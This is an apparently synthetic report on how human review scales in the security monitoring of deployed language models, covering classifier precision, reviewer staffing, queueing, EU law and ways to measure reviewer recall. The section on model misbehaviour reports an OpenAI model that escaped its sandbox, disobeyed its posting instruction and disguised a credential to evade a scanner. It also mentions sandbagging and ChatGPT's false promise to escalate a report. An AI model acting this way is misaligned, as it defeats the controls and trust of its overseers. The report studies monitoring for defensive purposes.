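# Human review in the security monitoring of deployed language models: where it stops scaling and what replaces it

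## What security monitoring looks for and what people do in it

Security monitoring of a deployed language model means checking its traffic for misuse by users and for harmful or unauthorised actions by the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both run such monitoring and publish accounts of it. Software does most of the monitoring. Human review is the part that needs a person to read a conversation, the record of an AI agent's actions, or an account's history, and decide whether it is harmful and what to do about it.

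To compare methods on the same figures, this report uses an invented deployment with 10 million conversations a day, 100 of them seriously harmful. Conversations start at about 116 a second, and one in 100,000 is worth finding. The company's review budget, the number of cases its available people can read in a given time, covers only a small fraction of these conversations. Its coverage, the share of traffic that the monitoring examines by any means, can still be complete if software examines everything. The practical work is therefore choosing what people read and finding out what that choice leaves unread.

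### Misuse by users and misbehaviour by models

Misuse includes fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons and child abuse material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas: cyber operations, surveillance, influence operations, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities). Paganini's *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (2026) covers one of the cyber cases; "secrets" here means passwords, access keys and the like. Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, so they don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

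A model can misbehave even when its user means no harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked for long stretches on its own inside the company. On one task, a public contest in training a small language model quickly, it was told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But under the contest's rules, entrants were to submit through a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of the closed environment meant to keep it off the outside network, then followed the contest's rules instead of its instructions. AI companies usually call such behaviour "misalignment", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it beside misuse as something to guard against once the public has access to a model.

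A reviewer needs different evidence for misuse and misbehaviour. With misuse, the hard part is often working out what the user intends, since a thief and a hired security tester may type the same request. With misbehaviour, the reviewer needs to know what the model had permission to do. Submitting code to a public page is an ordinary act, and only someone who knew about the Slack instruction would see anything wrong with it. The OpenAI model also disguised an access credential so that an automated scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI concluded that single steps can look acceptable when the sequence does not, which means a reviewer who sees one action at a time will miss the problem.

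The remedies also differ. A company can close a fraudster's account, but a fault in the model is present in every account, and in this case OpenAI suspended access to the model until it had built new safeguards. A company also cannot list all such faults in advance. Sheahan (2026) points out in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, which is a reason to monitor traffic even after thorough laboratory testing.

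### Blocking in real time and checking afterwards

A company can intervene during a conversation or review it afterward, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) distinguishes the two. In real time, Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that score or label each conversation for a particular kind of harm. When a classifier detects, say, an attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A simpler tool checks for child abuse images by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known material, so nobody has to look at the picture again to judge it.

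Offline monitoring checks conversations after they have happened. Anthropic's offline monitoring groups conversations by topic, summarises the activity of whole accounts, and compares unusual behaviour with outside reports of attacks. The harm may already be done by then, but the check can cover the complete conversation and the account's other conversations, and it can wait for a person. A real-time block has to be decided from a fragment of the conversation while the user waits for a reply, and each mistaken block interrupts someone with a legitimate purpose. At 116 new conversations a second, people can't make those decisions, so human review belongs almost entirely to offline monitoring.

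Reviewing actions after the fact and intervening in real time are not always separate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents works after the fact, but a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI's safeguards for its long-running model include a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. The user, rather than a member of a security team, then looks and decides in close to real time whether the work should go on.

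Several automated steps usually come between the raw traffic and a human reviewer. A flag is any automated signal that a conversation or account may need attention. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring of its internal traffic as a stack. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal numerical state instead of its text. The next layer is a model reviewer, a language model instructed to read a conversation and judge it as a human reviewer would. Above it are an investigative agent, then an automated investigation, and finally a human response. A cascade is an arrangement in which checks that need little compute run on all the traffic, and checks that need more run only on what the earlier ones passed on. Triage is the sorting of flagged cases by urgency, which determines which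 ones a person reads.

### Three uses of human judgement

AI companies employ people to read conversations for quite different purposes, and public discussion tends to run them together.

Some reviewers rate outputs to help the company train a better model. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) adds that the contractors check whether a reply answers the prompt and whether it is condescending, flattering, full of emojis or written in "AI-speak". The contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour, and one complained that the instructions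 keep changing and often contradict one another.

Project Lily raises privacy questions, since OpenAI concedes that its filters let some personal details through. But it is very weak evidence about security monitoring because, as Tech Times UK notes, it runs entirely apart from the safety teams that look for threats of harm. Anyone judging whether OpenAI's monitoring is adequate should not count the project's hundreds of readers as part of it.

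Other people label examples so that engineers can train a classifier or measure how well it works. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reviewers read records of AI agents at work and mark those in which the agent misbehaved, for instance by cheating on its task. METR then tested whether language models could pick out the same records. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran the test with newer models. Engineers treat the human labels as correct in such work, so when a label is wrong, they will train the classifier to repeat the mistake on other records or mark it down for being right.

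Reviewers also handle live cases, where they decide what happens to an actual account or agent. A mistake here lets an attacker carry on or shuts out an innocent customer. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's internal monitor checked tens of millions of coding records over five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams. People therefore saw fewer than one record in 10,000, and real problems were rarer still, because many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately attacking the system to test it.

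People do two jobs in security monitoring, deciding live cases and labelling. Both jobs draw on the same people's limited time, since whoever is best at the first is usually the best person to do the second.

### Four numbers for judging a check

Four ratios describe how well any check works, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Suppose that 1,000 conversations include 20 harmful ones, and that a classifier gives these results:

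| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all conversations that are in fact harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the check flags: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the check flags by mistake: 49 of 980, or 5%.
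- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are in fact harmful: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. They have different denominators. The false-positive rate divides by everything harmless, which is nearly all the traffic, while precision divides by the pile of flags on the reviewers' desks. Precision also depends on the base rate. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

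precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A recall of 80% at a false-positive rate of 5% is realistic. Hall and Thompson found roughly these rates for the strongest AI auditors when an agent was sandbagging, or hiding what it can do. In the deployment with 10 million conversations a day, where the base rate is 0.001%, the same check finds 80 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 5% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which makes about 500,000 false alarms. Precision drops from one flag in four to roughly one in 6,250, although the classifier has not changed. A claim that a monitor "catches 80% of cases" is therefore incomplete without the false-positive rate and the base rate of the traffic.

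The table includes the four harmful conversations that the classifier missed. In a live deployment, a company learns of such misses only if somebody reads unflagged conversations, so recall is the hardest of the four numbers to obtain.

### The limit of volume and the limit of difficulty

AI safety research first treated the shortage of human judgement as a problem about training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how pleased the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on those may score well by hiding the mess. The paper gave the name "scalable oversight" to the task of making the most of a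 "limited oversight budget". One of its proposals was to let the system see its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, chosen either at random or for how much the feedback would teach it. Security monitoring teams face the same choice when they divide reviewers' time between random samples and the cases that look most informative.

Amodei and colleagues also considered having a person approve an agent's risky actions, but objected that there might be too many of them or that they might come too fast. Both objections are about quantity. They assumed that a person who looked closely would judge correctly.

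Later work dropped that assumption. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The term has had both meanings since. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as separate sources of the problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reads the later meaning into the 2016 paper by crediting it with the question about systems beyond their evaluators' abilities.

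Human review reaches a limit of volume when there are more cases than people can read, even though a competent reader would judge any one of them correctly. It reaches a limit of difficulty when that reader would still get the case wrong with unlimited time. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes much the same distinction, between mistakes that people make because they lack time, attention or care and poor judgements that persist even with perfect information and extended time.

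Overcoming one limit can leave the other in place. Suppose any trained reviewer can recognize 90 of the day's 100 harmful conversations, but the other 10 involve specialist biology that the reviewer cannot tell from coursework. A perfect sorting system could put all 100 at the top of the pile, and an enormous staff could read every conversation. Either would overcome the limit of volume, but the reviewers would still clear the 10 biology conversations as harmless.

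Debate is a proposal for making difficult cases easier to judge, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. It might help the reviewer with those 10 conversations, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a person must still judge between competing explanations, and that the evidence for debate is mainly theoretical. Debate also doesn't identify which 10 of the 10 million conversations need a debate, and each one takes up a reviewer's time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers better selection and training of reviewers probably insufficient for hard research tasks, because human judgement itself is the constraint.

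Whether volume or difficulty limits human review first depends on the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes. They are writing about code and experiments inside AI laboratories, but volume is at least as likely to be the first limit for user traffic, where a competent reader can recognise much of the fraud on sight.

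These limits can also occur together. When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it had to review about 1,300 transcripts. Many were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which is longer than several novels. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, which Hall and Thompson estimate cost roughly $400,000. This dealt with the volume, but the investigators still had to judge whether the agents had read the transcripts correctly, and METR warned that the agents may have made errors nobody caught.

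## Working out how much human review a deployment needs

The number of reviewers a deployment needs depends mainly on how many cases reach them and how long each case takes. Laws or company policies require a person to review some cases, however good the software is. These cases are usually a small part of the load, but a company can't drop them when it is short of staff, so the estimate starts with them.

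### Decisions reserved for a person

Discussions of human review often cite three European Union rules together, although they bind different companies and require different things.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform that removes their content or closes their account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Article 20(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The rule has applied since 17 February 2024, and since 2023 for the very largest platforms. It covers only complaints, so software may close an account without human review, provided that a person is involved once the user objects. How much that person must do is unclear. Supervision could mean reading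 every complaint or checking a share of the answers that software drafts, which needs far fewer people.

This duty applies only to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public. Small companies are exempt. Most chatbot conversations are private, so they probably fall outside the rule, though it may cover features for publishing or sharing content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accordingly covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

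Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies much more widely. Since 25 May 2018 it has bound any organisation that handles personal data under the regulation, including companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human look at it.

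It is unsettled whether losing a chatbot account is significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. Someone who used a free account for recipes would have a poor case, but a developer whose business depends on the model would have a much better one. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and found that human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. In their guidance, Europe's data protection authorities likewise expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. A company that relies on human review to satisfy Article 22 therefore can't have someone simply approve each decision in ten seconds.

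The EU's Court of Justice went further the same year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score might count as the decision where reviewers nearly always follow it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes up most often in this context, but it probably matters least. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, including by understanding their limits, guarding against trusting them too much, and overriding or stopping them. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions, but not monitoring chatbot traffic for misuse. Article 14 will therefore rarely bind a security monitoring team, though it can bind a customer who builds a hiring tool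 on the same model. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems to comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

Companies also reserve some decisions for people by their own policy, and referral to the police is the clearest example. According to *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to a small team of trained reviewers, who can ban the account and may refer the case to law enforcement if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases when it published the policy. Keeping the referral decision with a person makes sense because a mistaken referral can send armed officers to an innocent person's door and a missed one can lead to deaths.

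Finding a threat in advance takes far more review than answering the police afterwards. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported for the Associated Press that Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI after two shootings. The alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning their crimes. OpenAI said it had cooperated with law enforcement in both cases, but that does not show that its reviewers had identified either user beforehand. Once investigators have a name, a company only has to retrieve a record. To refer someone to the police before a crime, it has to find the conversation among millions and judge how serious it is, and every false alarm also takes up a reviewer's time. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, a wider group than online platforms, to inform the authorities promptly when they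 become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't require them to search for it. Anthropic (2026) made 15,079 reports to the center between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from fingerprint matches with known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued material, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers to children. Confirming every report in the last two groups by hand would mean reviewing about 12 a day, plus the classifier's false positives.

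### From traffic to flags

Flags make up most of the load. With *N* for the number of conversations a day, *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

flags per day = *N* × [*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

The first term counts the harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and the second counts the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

Suppose the company with 10 million conversations a day has a good classifier, with a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 94 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer who spends 5 minutes on each flag and reads for 6 hours a day can review 72, so the company needs about 1,390 reviewers on duty each day. Each would see a seriously harmful conversation about once every 15 working days. If an employee works 220 days a year, the company has to employ about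 2,300 people to cover every day of the year.

Nearly all this work is clearing harmless conversations. Perfect recall would add only 6 flags a day, whereas halving the false-positive rate would free almost 700 reviewers. In the next table, recall stays at 94% and only the false-positive rate changes.

| False-positive rate | Flags a day | Harmful conversations among the flags | Reviewers on duty |
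|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,093 | 1 in 1,065 | 1,390 |
| 0.1% | 10,094 | 1 in 107 | 140 |
| 0.01% | 1,094 | 1 in 12 | 15 |
| 0.001% | 194 | 1 in 2 | 3 |

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins on computer systems. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. In Axelsson's example, about 20 of the million log records written each day belong to an attack, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1 harmless record in 100,000 also raises about 10 false alarms a day, so only two thirds of its alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Serious harm in the invented deployment is half as common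 as attacks in his example, so a detector there would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 200,000 to reach the same precision.

A company can't simply choose a row of the table, because raising the score at which its classifier flags a conversation removes some of the 94 true flags along with the false ones. Adding more automated stages between the classifier and the reviewers usually loses fewer true flags for the same reduction in flags sent to review.

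Running several classifiers at once, as Anthropic can, also raises more false alarms than running any one of them. If ten classifiers each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their mistakes fall on different conversations, together they flag about 1% of harmless traffic. The review load is then the one in the first row of the table, although each classifier alone would be in the second.

Each additional kind of harm a company looks for therefore needs more staff. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a time when OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, it did not see how many disturbing conversations there were. In the invented deployment, a new classifier for distress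 with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about 10,000 false alarms a day, enough work for 139 more reviewers. Distress may also be much more common than the serious harms in the example, and if so, the true flags would add noticeably to the load too.

The 5 minutes per case is also an assumption, and it suits a short exchange. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts run to more than a million words, which would take one person about 67 hours, or eleven working days, to read at 250 words a minute. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, so a reviewer could start with those messages and read much less. But a delusion that builds up over weeks is hard to judge from single messages,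 and a team that budgets 5 minutes a case will either skim such accounts or fall behind.

Large services have far more traffic than the invented one. The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, ChatGPT would handle about 143 million conversations a day. With the same classifier and reading speed, OpenAI would need nearly 20,000 reviewers on duty.

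### Backlogs and spare capacity

If the company hires 1,300 reviewers instead of the calculated 1,390, they clear 93,600 flags a day and leave about 6,500 unreviewed. After a month, nearly 195,000 flags are waiting, which is two days' work for the whole team, and after a year the backlog is 25 days' work. It keeps growing as long as flags arrive faster than the team can review them. If the reviewers take flags in order, each new one waits behind all the others, so a fairly small shortage of staff eventually makes every review late.

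Exactly 1,390 reviewers would not be enough either, because cases arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. When arrivals bunch together, a queue forms, and a team with no spare time never catches up. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival, where handling times and the gaps between arrivals both vary at random.

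Let *S* be the average handling time and *T* the average time from a case's arrival until the reviewer finishes it. Utilisation, *u*, is the share of the reviewer's time that incoming cases take up, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by *S*. On average, the number of cases in the system is the arrival rate multiplied by *T*. A new case has to wait while the reviewer deals with those, at *S* each, and then takes *S* itself. So

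*T* = *uT* + *S*, which gives *T* = *S* / (1 − *u*).

At 80% utilisation, a case takes 5 times its handling time to finish, so a 5-minute case is finished 25 minutes after it arrives. At 95%, it takes 20 times its handling time, or 100 minutes. At 99%, it takes more than eight hours, even though the reviewer is still idle 1% of the time. A manager who looks only at how busy reviewers are will see little difference between 95% and 99%.

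A larger team decides cases faster if its members share one queue, because the next case goes to whoever is free first. With ten reviewers at 80% utilisation, a 5-minute case takes about 6 minutes from arrival to decision, compared with 25 minutes if each reviewer has a separate queue. For a team of more than a thousand, ordinary random variation adds little delay.

Surges still matter because flags don't arrive independently. A trick for getting around a model's safeguards can spread online in an afternoon, and a faulty update can double a classifier's false-positive rate overnight. Suppose the flags in the invented deployment double for one day. A team that normally runs at 80% utilisation, with about 1,740 people on duty, clears the backlog in three days, while a team at 95%, with about 1,460, needs eighteen. The 280 extra reviewers look idle for part of most weeks, and they are the most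 likely to be cut when the company wants to save money.

An overloaded team can use triage to read the most urgent cases within minutes while the others wait, and for threats to life it plainly should. The lowest-ranked cases may then never be read, so the backlog lowers recall in a way that is easy to overlook. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the ranking separates dangerous cases from harmless ones.

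### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes enough about its account bans for a rough calculation on real cases. It reported 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. A banned user can appeal by asking Anthropic to review the decision. The last two rows below assume 15 minutes a case and the same 6 hours of reading a day.

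| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reviewers needed to read every appeal | 12 | 92 |
| Reviewers needed to read every ban | 330 | 2,600 |

The last two rows are estimates of the work, and Anthropic's real staffing may be quite different. Still, they show why a company might let software close accounts and have people review only the appeals. Reading the appeals takes under 4% of the work of reading every ban, and it focuses human review on users who care enough to object.

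They also show how quickly such an estimate goes out of date. A team of 12 could have handled every appeal in the second half of 2025, but the same team would have cleared only about 52,000 of the 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. A company cannot recruit and train seven times as many reviewers in a few weeks, so it would have to accept a backlog, spend less time on each appeal or hand part of the work to software.

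The 10.6% reversal rate covers only bans that were appealed, and users who appeal are not a random sample, so it can't simply be applied to all bans, which would give about 1.2 million wrongly banned accounts. Someone banned by mistake has more reason to appeal than a spammer with many other accounts, and this makes the error rate higher among appeals than among bans in general. But many innocent users will switch to a competitor instead of appealing, and their bans are not counted among the reversals. The 42,000 reversals are only 0.37% of all bans. That would be a minimum for the error rate if every reversal were right, but reviewers make mistakes in both directions. The true rate could be almost anywhere between 0.37% and 10.6%, or even outside that range.

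Estimating the share of mistaken bans directly would take little reviewer time. Reading 1,000 bans chosen at random, at 15 minutes each, would take 42 reviewer-days. If reviewers found that 10% were mistaken, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way, not counting the reviewers' own errors.

The rise in the reversal rate, from 3.3% to 10.6%, deserves more attention than the rate itself. Roughly the same share of banned users appealed in both periods, so a greater willingness to appeal doesn't explain the rise. Anthropic may have banned users more broadly and caught more innocent ones, or it may have become more lenient on appeal, but we can't tell which from these totals.

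Bans measure how much a company enforces its rules, and a company that stopped looking for violations would report none. An almost eightfold rise in bans therefore does not mean that misuse grew eightfold. Anthropic bans accounts for breaches of its terms of service and for use from unsupported regions, as well as for harmful use. New detection software, more users or a batch of automatically created accounts could each raise the total without any change in how often people try to do harm.

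### What hiring can fix

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" at OpenAI that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. This is one insider's account, but OpenAI's own policy also describes the reviewers who handle threats to others as a small team, and a rough calculation makes it plausible that they fall behind. Twenty reviewers at 72 cases a day could read 1,440 conversations, or about one in 100,000 of the 143 million ChatGPT conversations a day on a cautious estimate.

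Reports from users add to the review queue. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful content that ChatGPT had produced for a supposed 13-year-old, including fictional suicide notes. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records a single reply, which did not address the content. The test is too small to show whether anyone read the other 19. Some reports may never reach the queue. When Brooks wanted to alert OpenAI to what had happened to him, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. Adler counts this among ChatGPT's false promises.

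More reviewers would shorten a queue of ordinary cases in a widely spoken language, but they help less when a case needs a particular person. Suppose that one flag in 2,000, or 50 a day, is in a language that only a few of the company's reviewers read. One reviewer could handle all 50 in less than a day. But if some of them may be threats to life, someone who reads the language has to be available at all hours. If reviewers each read for 6 hours a day and work 220 days a year, that takes seven people. Machine translation lets others take a first look, but it is most likely to get slang and veiled threats wrong.

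Subject experts are scarce in the same way. Biology conversations that general reviewers can't tell from coursework have to go to a biologist. The queueing formula for a single reviewer roughly describes this biologist's workload, so waits are long when utilisation is high, and the biologist probably has other duties as well. General reviewers also make mistakes on cases they are qualified to judge, and adding more reviewers doesn't change each one's error rate.

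Reviewing can also harm the people who do it, though the evidence on AI companies' reviewers is thin. LADbible, relaying another outlet's investigation, reported on workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama. The workers claimed bonuses for speed and accuracy encouraged them to look at even more of it. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets, and Sama said it had offered counselling. Sama ended its work for OpenAI in 2022, earlier than planned. People who decide live cases read much the same material as these labellers did.

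Better classifiers may make this worse for the reviewers who remain. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the day's 94 harmful conversations are spread over 1,390 reviewers, most of whom will see none in an ordinary week. At 0.001%, three reviewers read all 94 each day, or about 31 each. False alarms can be distressing too, since they include violent fiction and victims' accounts of abuse. A company that limits each person to two hours of such reading a day needs three times as many reviewers as the table shows, and it should include the extra staff in the cost of the better classifier.

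Hiring more reviewers shortens only the part of the delay that conversations spend in the review queue. If a company runs its offline checks once a night, a conversation waits 12 hours on average before any software flags it, so cutting the queue from 100 minutes to 25 makes little difference to the total. Running the checks continuously would help more. Even then, a reviewer with no queue needs several minutes to read a conversation and decide, which may be too long for a user in immediate danger. OpenAI has therefore trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal intent during the conversation by directing users to the 988 crisis line in the United States or to Samaritans in Britain.

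## Measuring what reviewers catch, alone and with AI help

Staffing estimates count the cases reviewers read and assume that reviewers judge them correctly. In the invented deployment, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.01% sends 1,094 conversations a day to 15 reviewers, and 94 of these are harmful. Reviewers who recognise 80% of the harmful ones will act on 75 and clear the other 19. The company can't find those 19 in its records, because they look the same as conversations that were correctly cleared.

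### Known cases in the queue

A company can measure its reviewers' recall by mixing known harmful conversations into their work without telling them which ones they are. If the team recognises 170 of 200 such cases, its recall is about 85%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The company can measure the false-positive rate in the same way, using known harmless cases. Reading 200 cases at 5 minutes each takes less than three reviewer-days.

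Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the X-ray system adds an image of a gun or an explosive to the scan of a traveller's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

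Scoring reviewers individually takes far more known harmful cases than scoring the team as a whole. Telling a reviewer with 90% recall from one with 80% takes about 200 such cases for each reviewer. If one in every 100 cases is a planted harmful one, a reviewer who reads 72 cases a day needs about 280 working days to see 200 of them, more than a working year. The 15 reviewers together see 200 in about 19 working days.

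The result also depends on where the known cases come from. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used two sets of known errors in code that ChatGPT had written. People had noticed the errors in one set while rating ChatGPT's answers, and contractors had inserted subtle errors to create the other. The first set was more natural but typically easier, since somebody had already caught every error in it. For the same reason, a monitoring team that tests its reviewers only on cases people have already caught will overestimate their recall. Staged cases can be harder but may not resemble what attackers do, so it makes sense to use both and report the scores separately.

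Reviewers also need separate scores for recognising that something is wrong and for working out what happened. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) presents a way to test security operations centres, the teams that investigate alarms about possible break-ins to an organisation's computers. Testers inject known attacks, then assess how well analysts identify an attack and how well they investigate it. A reviewer of chatbot traffic can likewise recognise that an account is fraudulent but misjudge how many victims it has.

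### Agreement between two readers

Known cases need an answer that somebody has already settled. Double reading does not: two reviewers judge the same conversation independently, and the company compares their verdicts. The obvious measure is how often they agree, but it means little when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
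|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 10 | 979 | 989 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 980 of 1,000 conversations, or 98%. But they agree on only one of the 21 conversations that at least one of them called harmful. Nearly all their agreement is on ordinary conversations that anyone would clear.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

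κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer gave as many harmful verdicts as they actually did but assigned them at random. Both reviewers call 1.1% of conversations harmful. By chance, they would both say "harmful" for 0.011 × 0.011 of the conversations and both say "harmless" for 0.989 × 0.989, which adds up to 0.9782. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9782) / (1 − 0.9782), or about 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each reviewer had called half the conversations harmful, the same 98% agreement would give a kappa of 0.96.

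A lower rate of agreement can be much better evidence of a shared standard than a higher one. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.82 for the screeners who selected papers for their survey by title and abstract. The screeners kept 284 of 1,391 papers, about a fifth. If each screener accepted papers at that rate, they agreed on roughly 94% of them.

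Kappa is unstable when harmful conversations are rare. If the two reviewers in the example had agreed on 2 harmful conversations instead of 1, with the same totals, kappa would have risen from 0.08 to 0.17. A team gets a steadier figure by having two reviewers read a sample in which harmful cases are common. That figure is comparable only with those from samples with a similar share of harmful cases, because kappa changes with that share even when the reviewers' skill does not.

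Double reading can also give a rough estimate of how many harmful conversations both reviewers missed. Suppose each finds 60 in a batch, and 48 of them are the same. The second reviewer found 48 of the first one's 60, which suggests a recall of 80% and a total of 75 harmful conversations. Together they found 72, so about 3 remain. But this assumes that their misses are unrelated. If the batch also holds 10 harmful biology conversations that both mistake for coursework, the estimate leaves them out, and kappa doesn't fall either.

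### Rare harm is easier to miss

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

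Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe studied expert mammogram readers, who missed 30% of cancers in normal clinical practice. The readers missed only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the images, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*.

How often people spot a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see fraud every day may therefore still miss the one biological weapons case of the year.

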